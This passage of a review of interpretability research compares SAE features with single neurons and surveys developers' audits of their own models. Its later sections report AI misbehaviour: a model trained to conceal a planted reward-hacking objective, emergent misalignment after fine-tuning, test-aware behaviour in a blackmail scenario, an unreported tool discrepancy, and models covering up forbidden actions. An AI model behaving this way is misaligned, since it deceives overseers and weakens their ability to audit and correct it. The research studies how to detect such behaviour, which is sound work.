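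However, the largest SAE also had four times as many active features per input as the two smaller ones. When the researchers gave the smaller SAEs the same number, the dip disappeared. Splitting may therefore come mainly from too strict a limit on active features. This supports the idea that splitting is avoidable, but not that a larger dictionary prevents it. Raising the limit can also make features less stable. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments, going from 32 to 80 active features increased the share of unstable features from 5 to 12 per cent.

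The theory fits the seed experiments better than it first appears to. Under the theory, common features should be more stable than rare ones, as Gerasimov and colleagues found. The number of matching features can also rise while their share falls. In Llama, 30 per cent of features matched, or about 39,000, compared with 42 per cent in Pythia, or about 14,000, although the two models are not directly comparable.

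The main gap is that Peng and colleagues tested their theory on embedding models. An embedding is a model's final output and no later layer computes with it, so even perfectly reproducible features there could not show which units a language model uses to produce its answers. They suggest the residual stream as a natural next place to test the theory.

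## Single neurons as the alternative to SAE features

An SAE's features depend on its random seed, training text and dictionary size. Neurons are part of the model itself, so everyone who studies the same model gets the same neurons, with no reconstruction error. Researchers turned to SAE features because most neurons seemed too polysemantic to interpret, but several studies from 2026 argue that the field gave up on neurons too early.

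Neurons in most recent models are slightly more complicated than the ReLU neurons of the early work. Each one computes two dot products with the incoming activation *h*, applies a smooth relative of ReLU called SiLU to the first, and multiplies the results:

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g\cdot h)\,(u\cdot h)$$

The neuron then adds *aw* to the residual stream, where *w* is a fixed vector. The first factor works as a gate, because *a* stays close to zero when *g·h* is strongly negative. When the gate is open, *a* has the same sign as *u·h*, so one neuron can add *w* in some contexts and subtract it in others.

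### Circuits made of neurons

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks and colleagues needed far fewer SAE features than neurons to account for subject-verb agreement. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* repeats the comparison on Llama 3.1 8B and finds that the gap came from two choices of method.

One difference was what counted as a neuron. The earlier baseline used the entries of the MLP's output, after the second matrix has mixed the neurons together. Those entries are no more natural a unit than any other directions in the output space. Using the actual neurons, which come before that matrix, made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

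The researchers also had to choose how to estimate each neuron's effect. Averaging gradients at several points can be noisy in deep models, so they froze the attention weights, the rescaling factors and the curved part of SiLU at their values for each prompt, which made a single gradient enough. Each neuron also multiplies two factors together, and multiplying each factor by its gradient counts their product twice. If the factors are 2 and 3, the product is 6, but the two contributions add up to 12. Halving both contributions corrects the total.

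With both changes, about 200 neurons reproduced nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb, and ablating them removed nearly all of it. The neuron circuits were about as small as the circuits built from SAEs on the MLP outputs, and the SAE circuits could also include error nodes. The SAEs came from Llama Scope, whose features had weak effects in Cho and colleagues' ablations, so these SAEs may have been easy to match. However, tests on Gemma 2 models with Gemma Scope SAEs supported the same conclusion.

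The researchers also traced the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 influential neurons in the chat version of Llama and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, which fell into six groups that matched the groups in Claude's attribution graph. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name other states' capitals, and editing every group except the one for "state" changed the top answer. For most of 50 similar questions, changing a single neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

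This is good evidence that the two-step computation is not an artefact of transcoders. It doesn't show that neuron circuits are easy to read, since the researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret without grouping them.

### The case against superposition

Nick Cammarata makes the most ambitious argument for neurons in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay that the interpretability company Goodfire published in October 2026. He had helped find some of the classic evidence for superposition in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, and now thinks the field misread that evidence.

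In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. They took this to mean the network was storing the car feature among unrelated neurons for later neurons to read back out. But according to Cammarata, no later neuron reads that combination, and nobody seems to have published a second circuit of the same kind. Another famous neuron responded to both cats and cars. The news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post* (2026) describes Cammarata's new explanation that the neuron detects a V shape common to both.

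Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping the size and training data the same. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99 to 100 per cent. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. Smaller networks had more general neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, while larger ones had a neuron for each kind. This is stronger evidence than the reinterpreted examples, because under superposition a network short of neurons should mix unrelated concepts.

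For language models, Cammarata relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that examine each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". Roughly 90 per cent of poles had one main function, about 7 per cent had two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure, though it used different models and weaker tools.

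These percentages depend heavily on what counts as related. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls this recursive generalisation and treats it as orderly growth. The history explains how the meanings came to share a neuron, but someone who saw only the finished neuron might reasonably call it polysemantic. Cammarata acknowledges that the exact share depends on such thresholds and presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

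*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a polysemantic neuron does not prove superposition. Suppose two neurons represent two concepts along the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). Both neurons respond to both concepts, but there is no superposition because the directions are perpendicular and there are only as many concepts as neurons. Explaining away polysemantic neurons therefore removes some evidence for superposition without showing that it is absent.

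Other researchers reacted cautiously. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch, while Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but doesn't think it significantly changes the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of leading models. Hilton's objection could hold even if individual neurons are readable, because knowing what each neuron does doesn't explain how they work together. Cammarata agrees that it is still unclear how important combinations of neurons are.

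### Predicting a neuron's activity

Goodfire's companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tests the idea more formally on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model divides each MLP layer into many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

The researchers first ablated the weakest 92.2 per cent of the expert neurons' activations on every token. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9 per cent. Bricken and colleagues had warned that polysemantic neurons often seem to represent a single concept when researchers look only at the examples that activate them most strongly. But if weak activations contribute little, a description of the strong ones covers most of what the neuron does.

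Next, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons activated each neuron and which later neurons used its output, and grouped the cases into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. One neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. The researchers tested these descriptions in several ways. In one test, a model given only a neuron's description distinguished passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Using random text as the comparison makes this test easy, as it does for SAE labels.

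A harder test used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. After the neuron was ablated, the simulated values repaired 73 per cent of the damage that the best possible replacement could repair. For example, if ablation raised the loss by 10 units and the best replacement removed 8 of them, a score of 73 per cent would mean removing about 5.8. Unlike most labelling scores, this one measures whether the description captures the activity that affects the model's predictions. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

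Two replies question how far these results generalise. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9 per cent. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000, while the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent.

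For the largest Gemma 3 model, that is about 4,600 neurons in each of its 62 layers, whereas a TopK SAE typically uses between 32 and 150 features. The comparison is too favourable to the SAE, because replacing every layer's activations with reconstructions would probably raise the loss by much more than 2.9 per cent. Even so, a neuron-level account of one token is clearly long.

inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's figure looks less impressive when it includes the shared expert, which is active on every token and which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. Under their rule, the model then keeps about 18 per cent of its active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together reduces the share it needs to 12 per cent. The model is still sparse by this measure, though sparsity doesn't show that the remaining neurons have clear meanings.

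The other reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), concerns the choice of text. It argues that safety work needs explanations that hold in unfamiliar situations, and suggests testing neuron descriptions on jailbreaks, gibberish and patterns a model must learn from the prompt. A description could predict a neuron's activity well on ordinary text but fail on these inputs.

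### Reading outputs instead of inputs

Most descriptions of neurons are based on the text that activates them. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked instead at what neurons contribute to the output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on another about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds the word "John", although its inputs mix computer security with the Bible. An automated description based on the activating text doesn't include the name.

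A neuron's inputs can vary this much because the same next word may fit many contexts. Its output vector *w* is fixed, so its output is often simpler to describe. This neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it always promotes "John" by subtracting *w*. Someone who read *w* without checking the sign would conclude that the neuron suppresses "John".

To interpret the output vectors, Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens, which is based on a technique from Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It measures how a small change to the residual stream at one layer typically changes the final activation, averaged over many prompts. If *J* is the matrix of these average effects and *U* converts the final activation into logits, the tokens that a neuron promotes are those with the highest scores in

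$$U J w$$

Multiplying *w* by *U* alone, as Liu and Deng did with SAE decoder directions, leaves out what later layers do to the vector.

Shone and Dunlap report that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron could pass this test and still have two meanings if it promotes one concept when positive and an unrelated one when negative, because it never contributes both at once. The result therefore suggests that individual contributions are readable, which is a weaker claim than that every neuron has one meaning.

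Their other experiments address two objections to neurons. Neurons' outputs kept roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers, so researchers may not need a separate translation for each layer. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. Those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so knowledge can be spread across many neurons and still be readable.

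In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap compared neurons with other tools in practical tasks. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods. SAE features also tend to be worse at detection than trained classifiers, but using neurons doesn't require training a dictionary, so trying them takes much less compute.

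### What still favours SAEs

The 2026 studies weaken the earlier results that favoured SAE features over neurons, but they don't fully explain those results. Bricken and colleagues considered output tokens as well as the activating text in 2023 and still rated features far above neurons, so ignoring outputs can't account for the whole gap. Their small one-layer model may have had to share neurons among concepts more than a large model does. They also sampled weak activations, which Tigges and colleagues consider much less important.

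*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that SAEs on the network's early layers split some polysemantic neurons into clearer features and found curve detectors that had not been found by examining single neurons. Cammarata attributes the messy neurons to architectural problems in the late layers, which would not obviously explain results from the early layers.

Comparisons between networks give another reason to look beyond neurons. If two networks spread the same features over their neurons in different combinations, matching individual neurons will make the networks look less alike than they are. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) argue in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* that separating the features reveals similarities that superposition hides.

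The clearest remaining role for SAEs is in the residual stream, which has no neurons to read. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, and all of them add to a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions. Their output vectors outnumber the dimensions by more than 100 to 1, so they can't all be perpendicular, even if every neuron has a single meaning.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, because the residual stream needs compression much more and superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. A contributor to *We have strong evidence that interesting semantic features exist in superposition* argues that a network with sparse features would be inefficient if it used no superposition. Both can be right if the compression is mainly in the residual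 stream.

Neurons can still explain part of what the residual stream contains. Leaving out some rescaling, the strength of an activation along the refusal direction *r* is

$$h\cdot r = x_0\cdot r + \sum_k o_k\cdot r + \sum_j a_j\,(w_j\cdot r)$$

where $x_0$ is the token's starting vector, $o_k$ is the output of attention head *k*, and the last sum covers all the neurons in earlier layers. Unlike the breakdown into SAE features, this one has no reconstruction error. But it leaves the attention outputs unexplained, and Arditi and colleagues found that attention heads help carry the refusal signal from the request to the end of the prompt.

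### What would change for earlier findings

If neurons were the right units for MLP layers, many SAE results would still hold. Raising the Golden Gate Bridge feature would still make Claude describe itself as the bridge, because the experiment changed an activation along a known direction and recorded what happened. The dataset flaws that researchers found with SAEs would still be real. The 2024 refusal experiment would be unaffected, since it didn't use a dictionary.

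Claims about a model's parts, such as how many refusal features it has, are more vulnerable. Attribution graphs fall between these cases. The route from Dallas through Texas to Austin is well supported because edits to the original model confirmed it and neurons in Llama gave a similar result. The number of steps in a route is less certain because it depends on the type of transcoder. Only a study of the model's own components could settle that number.

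*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* recommends that new dictionary methods include a comparison with MLP neurons. It points out that Ameisen and colleagues compared their transcoders with neurons selected by activation strength, but did not run their gradient-based tracing on neurons. Without that test, it is hard to know how much of an attribution graph's clarity comes from the transcoder and how much from the tracing.

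## Analyses of frontier models by their developers

A developer can use an SAE to investigate a new model without settling whether the SAE's features are basic units. To be useful in practice, the features need to reveal problems that the model's answers don't, and other evidence needs to confirm those problems. Anthropic and OpenAI have published several such investigations of their own commercial models.

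### A model with a planted objective

Researchers can test an auditing tool on a model whose fault they already know. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained such a model for an auditing game, in which teams with different levels of access tried to work out what was wrong with it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a version based on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

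The model's training included synthetic documents about an invented Oxford study of reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. According to the study, all reward models share 52 biases, including higher scores for recipes that contain chocolate and lower scores for advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so. To succeed, an investigator must discover that the model has learned that its odd habits exploit errors in reward models, not just notice a habit such as adding chocolate to recipes.

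Success in the earlier work depended heavily on access to the training data. AI agents that audited the model with an SAE could find the cause if the SAE's own training text included the synthetic documents, but failed if it didn't. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that the SAE may have worked mainly as a complicated way of searching that text. In their new test, an SAE trained only on general text did not reliably help. Some of its features represented individual biases, such as one for chocolate in recipes, but none represented the idea of reward-model bias.

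Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues had found the same dependence on the SAE's training text when they rebuilt the refusal direction from SAE features. The problem is smaller for a developer, who can train the SAE on everything the model has seen. It could still arise if a model inferred an objective from many documents, none of which stated it.

### The toxic persona feature

OpenAI's best-known case concerns emergent misalignment, an unintended effect of fine-tuning. In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that training GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same result by fine-tuning GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, cars and other subjects. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance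 suggested robbing a bank.

To find out what had changed inside the model, they used an SAE with 2.1 million features, trained on the middle layer of GPT-4o with pretraining text. They proceeded as follows:

1. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts and ranked the features by how much their average strength had increased.
2. They steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 features.
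3. They kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving at least 90 per cent of the answers coherent.
4. They read the passages that activated those ten.

The feature with the strongest effect had the tenth-largest increase. It was active on quotations from morally dubious characters and on jailbreaks that ask a chatbot to play a role, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Several of the other nine were related to sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice. Adding the toxic persona direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

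Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned many kinds of character from its pretraining text. A malicious or mocking character is more likely to give bad car advice, so fine-tuning on such advice strengthens that character, and the model starts to behave like it in other ways too.

The researchers chose ten features from 1,000 by their effect on the output. This risks the problem that Makelov and colleagues described, in which an edit works through a path the model does not normally use. The suppression result is more independent of the selection, because the researchers had screened the features for their power to cause misalignment, not for their power to reduce it. OpenAI also found evidence that doesn't involve the SAE. When it used reinforcement learning to reward the reasoning model o3-mini for bad answers, the model's written reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona.

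The toxic persona feature explains only part of the misbehaviour. Steering with it produced more illegal suggestions but no more factual errors, while steering with a sarcasm feature could produce errors. No single feature reproduced the full pattern of misbehaviour in any of the fine-tuned models.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the feature could give early warning of misalignment by fine-tuning GPT-4o on mixtures of good and bad examples. The toxic persona feature became substantially more active once 5 per cent of the examples were bad, but misaligned answers appeared only at 25 per cent for health advice and 75 per cent for code. The feature was also more active in a model trained to cheat on coding tasks. That model scored zero on the main misalignment test, although other tests showed it had become more deceptive.

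In these experiments the researchers already knew which feature to watch. If they hadn't, they could have ranked features by how much their activity increased on the fine-tuning data alone. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features would still have been in the top 100, and an investigator reading those 100 labels might well have become suspicious. The toxic persona feature's activity also separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. But those models all came from similar short experiments, so nobody knows how often this test would give false alarms in ordinary training. Wang and colleagues call this a relatively straightforward case, because the misbehaviour was known in advance and easy to trigger.

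This is one of the few findings from a private SAE that outsiders have been able to follow up. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on four open-weight models. Fine-tuning on harmful data again strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and it weakened features for safety and for the assistant's identity. Steering with single features raised misalignment in aligned models to as much as 62 per cent and returned misaligned models almost to normal.

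Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents from an open pretraining collection for the text most closely tied to these features. They found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency, which fits OpenAI's suggestion that the characters come from pretraining.

### Signs that a model recognises a test

Developers release each major model with a system card that describes the model's abilities and the safety tests they ran. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the company's first to include tests from mechanistic interpretability. Much of that work concerned evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, the test is a poor guide to how it will behave in use.

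*Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, an article from the publication Transformer, reports that features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "rationalism and AI safety" grew stronger during training. They were active when Anthropic gave the model a series of emails designed to tempt it into blackmail. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model mentioned being tested much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more.

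The increase in misbehaviour suggests that some of the model's good behaviour depended on recognising the test, but the feature labels allow other explanations. "Fake or suspicious content" describes a fraudulent email as well as a staged one, so suppressing that feature might make the model less wary in general. A feature for AI safety could also represent how an AI system ought to behave, so suppressing it might cause misbehaviour even if the model still recognised the test.

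Even so, the experiment tested whether the features affected behaviour, which goes further than reading their labels. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind named the experiment as an influence.

In a later system card, Anthropic used features to investigate cases where a model had deceived by omission, such as by leaving out worrying information about Anthropic. The card also reports that the model's internal representations conflated roleplay with deception, so an active deception feature may mean only that the model is roleplaying.

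By the time of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, Anthropic was monitoring features while it trained the model. *Section 4b*, part of an outside summary of that system card, describes an automated process that periodically sampled transcripts from late in training and checked features for cheating, deception, evaluation awareness and distress. A companion page, *White-Box Interpretability*, adds that researchers applied the SAE to activations about two-thirds of the way through the model and used gradients to find the features that mattered causally. The feature labels included "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

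It is easy to read too much into such labels, as it was with Claude 3 Sonnet's "treacherous turns" feature, and outsiders can't examine the passages they are based on. Outsiders also can't rerun the tests or look for simpler explanations like those Heap and colleagues found in open models, because neither the models nor their SAEs are public.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) places the analysis of model internals in a section on how reliable the alignment assessment is. This is sensible, because internal analysis helps to judge whether the results of behavioural tests are likely to hold outside the tests. The card also reports that the model was among the best Anthropic had tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

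### One set of features for a whole turn

Monitoring transcripts with an ordinary SAE produces a great deal to read. If 50 features are active on each token, an answer of 1,000 tokens has 50,000 feature activations, and many of them concern syntax or particular words. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report a simple remedy. They average the activations over all *n* tokens in one turn of a conversation and train an SAE on the averages:

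$$\bar h = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} h_t$$

The 1,000-token answer then has about 50 active features in total. The researchers trained both kinds of SAE on Qwen2.5 7B and compared them on the puzzle of finding the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9. The model wrongly answered 95. The strongest features of the ordinary SAE were about digits and arithmetic, while the strongest feature of the turn-averaged SAE was about incorrect answers to number puzzles.

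Der and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the two SAEs. It picked the right turn out of ten 74 per cent of the time using turn-averaged features and 95 per cent of the time using ordinary features, which often included exact words from the text. But it chose the turn-averaged features as the more complete description of a turn 77 per cent of the time.

The loss of detail could matter in safety work, because a brief sign of deception could disappear in the average. A feature active on one token in 1,000, at strength 10, adds just 0.01 to the average along its direction. These results are also preliminary and come from a small open model.

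### Natural language autoencoders

An SAE can describe an activation only with the entries in its dictionary. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) uses sentences instead. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build one from two copies of the model they want to study. The "verbalizer" receives a single activation and writes a short description of it. The "reconstructor" receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises the average error

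$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert_2^2, \qquad z \sim \mathrm{AV}(h)$$

where AV is the verbalizer, *z* its description and AR the reconstructor. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for descriptions that allow a more accurate reconstruction.

This loss does not require the descriptions to be true or even readable, and without initial training the verbalizer wrote nonsense. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to describe what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. After this training, the NLAs typically explained 30 to 40 per cent of the variance in the activations, and reinforcement learning raised this to between 60 and 80 per cent. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into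 French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, which suggests that the two copies did not rely heavily on a private code.

The summaries probably influenced the results, because an NLA trained on imagined accounts of a model's thoughts will tend to write the same way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

NLAs also produce false claims. For example, given a text about Korean historical records, one named a source that the text didn't mention. Claims were more often right when they concerned a passage's general theme rather than its details, and when they recurred on several tokens rather than appearing on only one. The researchers could establish this only for claims about the text, which they could check. Claims about what the model is planning or suspects can't be checked this way, so they need support from other evidence.

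An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions referred to the user as a native Russian speaker long before the model wrote any Russian. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples, and they found some in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not.

In another case, the researchers used attribution graphs to study how Opus 4.6 handled a sum that it had to calculate with a tool. The correct answer was 491, but they had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool. The graph also contained a feature for numbers ending in 91, which was active before the tool returned its result and outweighed the one for 92. References to deception appeared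 only where the model misreported the result, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive.

Researchers can also edit a description, rebuild activations from the original and edited versions, and steer the model with the difference. In one test, they told Opus 4.6 that even numbers would earn a reward, then asked it for an odd number. The model usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions produced a direction that made odd answers more common, while a random direction had less effect. But the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and did not seem to reproduce on the public version of the model.

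### Evaluation awareness the model doesn't mention

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the NLA to look for evaluation awareness in 16 of Anthropic's tests. For each transcript, they generated descriptions at 50 random tokens of the model's answers and counted the transcript as "aware" if any description referred to a test. Among 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work at Anthropic, this method flagged two, both conversations about designing tests. It flagged more than 5 per cent of transcripts in 10 of the 16 tests. In seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it was being tested.

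Nobody can observe what the model represents about its situation, so the researchers checked whether the measure moved in the expected direction. It rose when they steered the model towards evaluation awareness and fell when they steered it away. When they rewrote the prompts of 11 tests to look more like real use, the measure fell or stayed the same, though several of the changes in it were small enough to be noise.

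These checks support using the measure to compare tests, but the measure doesn't give the probability that a model thinks it is being tested. In the blackmail test, it flagged fewer transcripts than a simple search for explicit statements did, probably because 50 random tokens often missed the relevant part of a long answer. Some descriptions only named a well-known benchmark. A model could recognise a coding benchmark and still solve the problem as it would for a customer. Showing that awareness changes behaviour therefore requires a further experiment, like the one on Sonnet 4.5.

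### Returning to the planted objective

The NLA succeeded on the auditing problem where the SAE had not. Without any training data, AI agents could identify the hidden objective using only conversations with the model and NLA descriptions. Typically, an agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and then found descriptions of this as a known reward-model bias. The NLA also helped agents that had all the training data. It didn't help agents that had only the pretraining text, which found the synthetic documents almost at once by searching for "reward model".

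The NLA's training text did not contain those documents, but the verbalizer started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already held information about the invented study. It may have used that information as well as the activation. This possibility weakens the description as evidence that the activation itself contained the idea, though it hardly matters to an auditor who only wants to find the objective. SAEs and probes are simple operations on an activation, so they can add less information of their own.

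Success also depended on which layer the NLA read. The output of an NLA trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint mentioned reward models, but the output of one trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned only particular biases. The NLA did not significantly increase the number of individual biases that agents found.

Another limitation is the amount of compute the NLA needs. It generates about 500 tokens for each activation, which makes it too slow to run on every token during a large model's training, though an SAE or a probe might be fast enough. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their code and trained NLAs for open models, so outside researchers can test the method even though they can't repeat the work on Claude.

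Anthropic has also kept improving simpler tools. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe a version of the J-lens that largely discards the groups of activations that give poor readings. Like the original, it uses one matrix for each layer, but it identified the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

### A shift towards nearer-term safety work

In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from its main long-term goal of explaining neural networks fully in terms of interpretable parts. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its priorities include monitoring for misalignment that a model doesn't express and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, alongside basic research on how models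 think and generalise. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

One of Lindsey's reasons is that reading a model's answers and written reasoning may become less effective at catching problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another is that Claude and other models have already attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators need to know why a model acted as it did, and the model's own explanation may not be enough.

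The team's change of direction is not evidence that SAE features are wrong, since SAEs can find a toxic persona without providing a complete explanation. Lindsey writes that the concern about written reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect activations directly. NLAs are one such method, but the false claims in their output limit how far investigators can rely on them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest using NLAs to generate hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses by other means, even if these require more resources.
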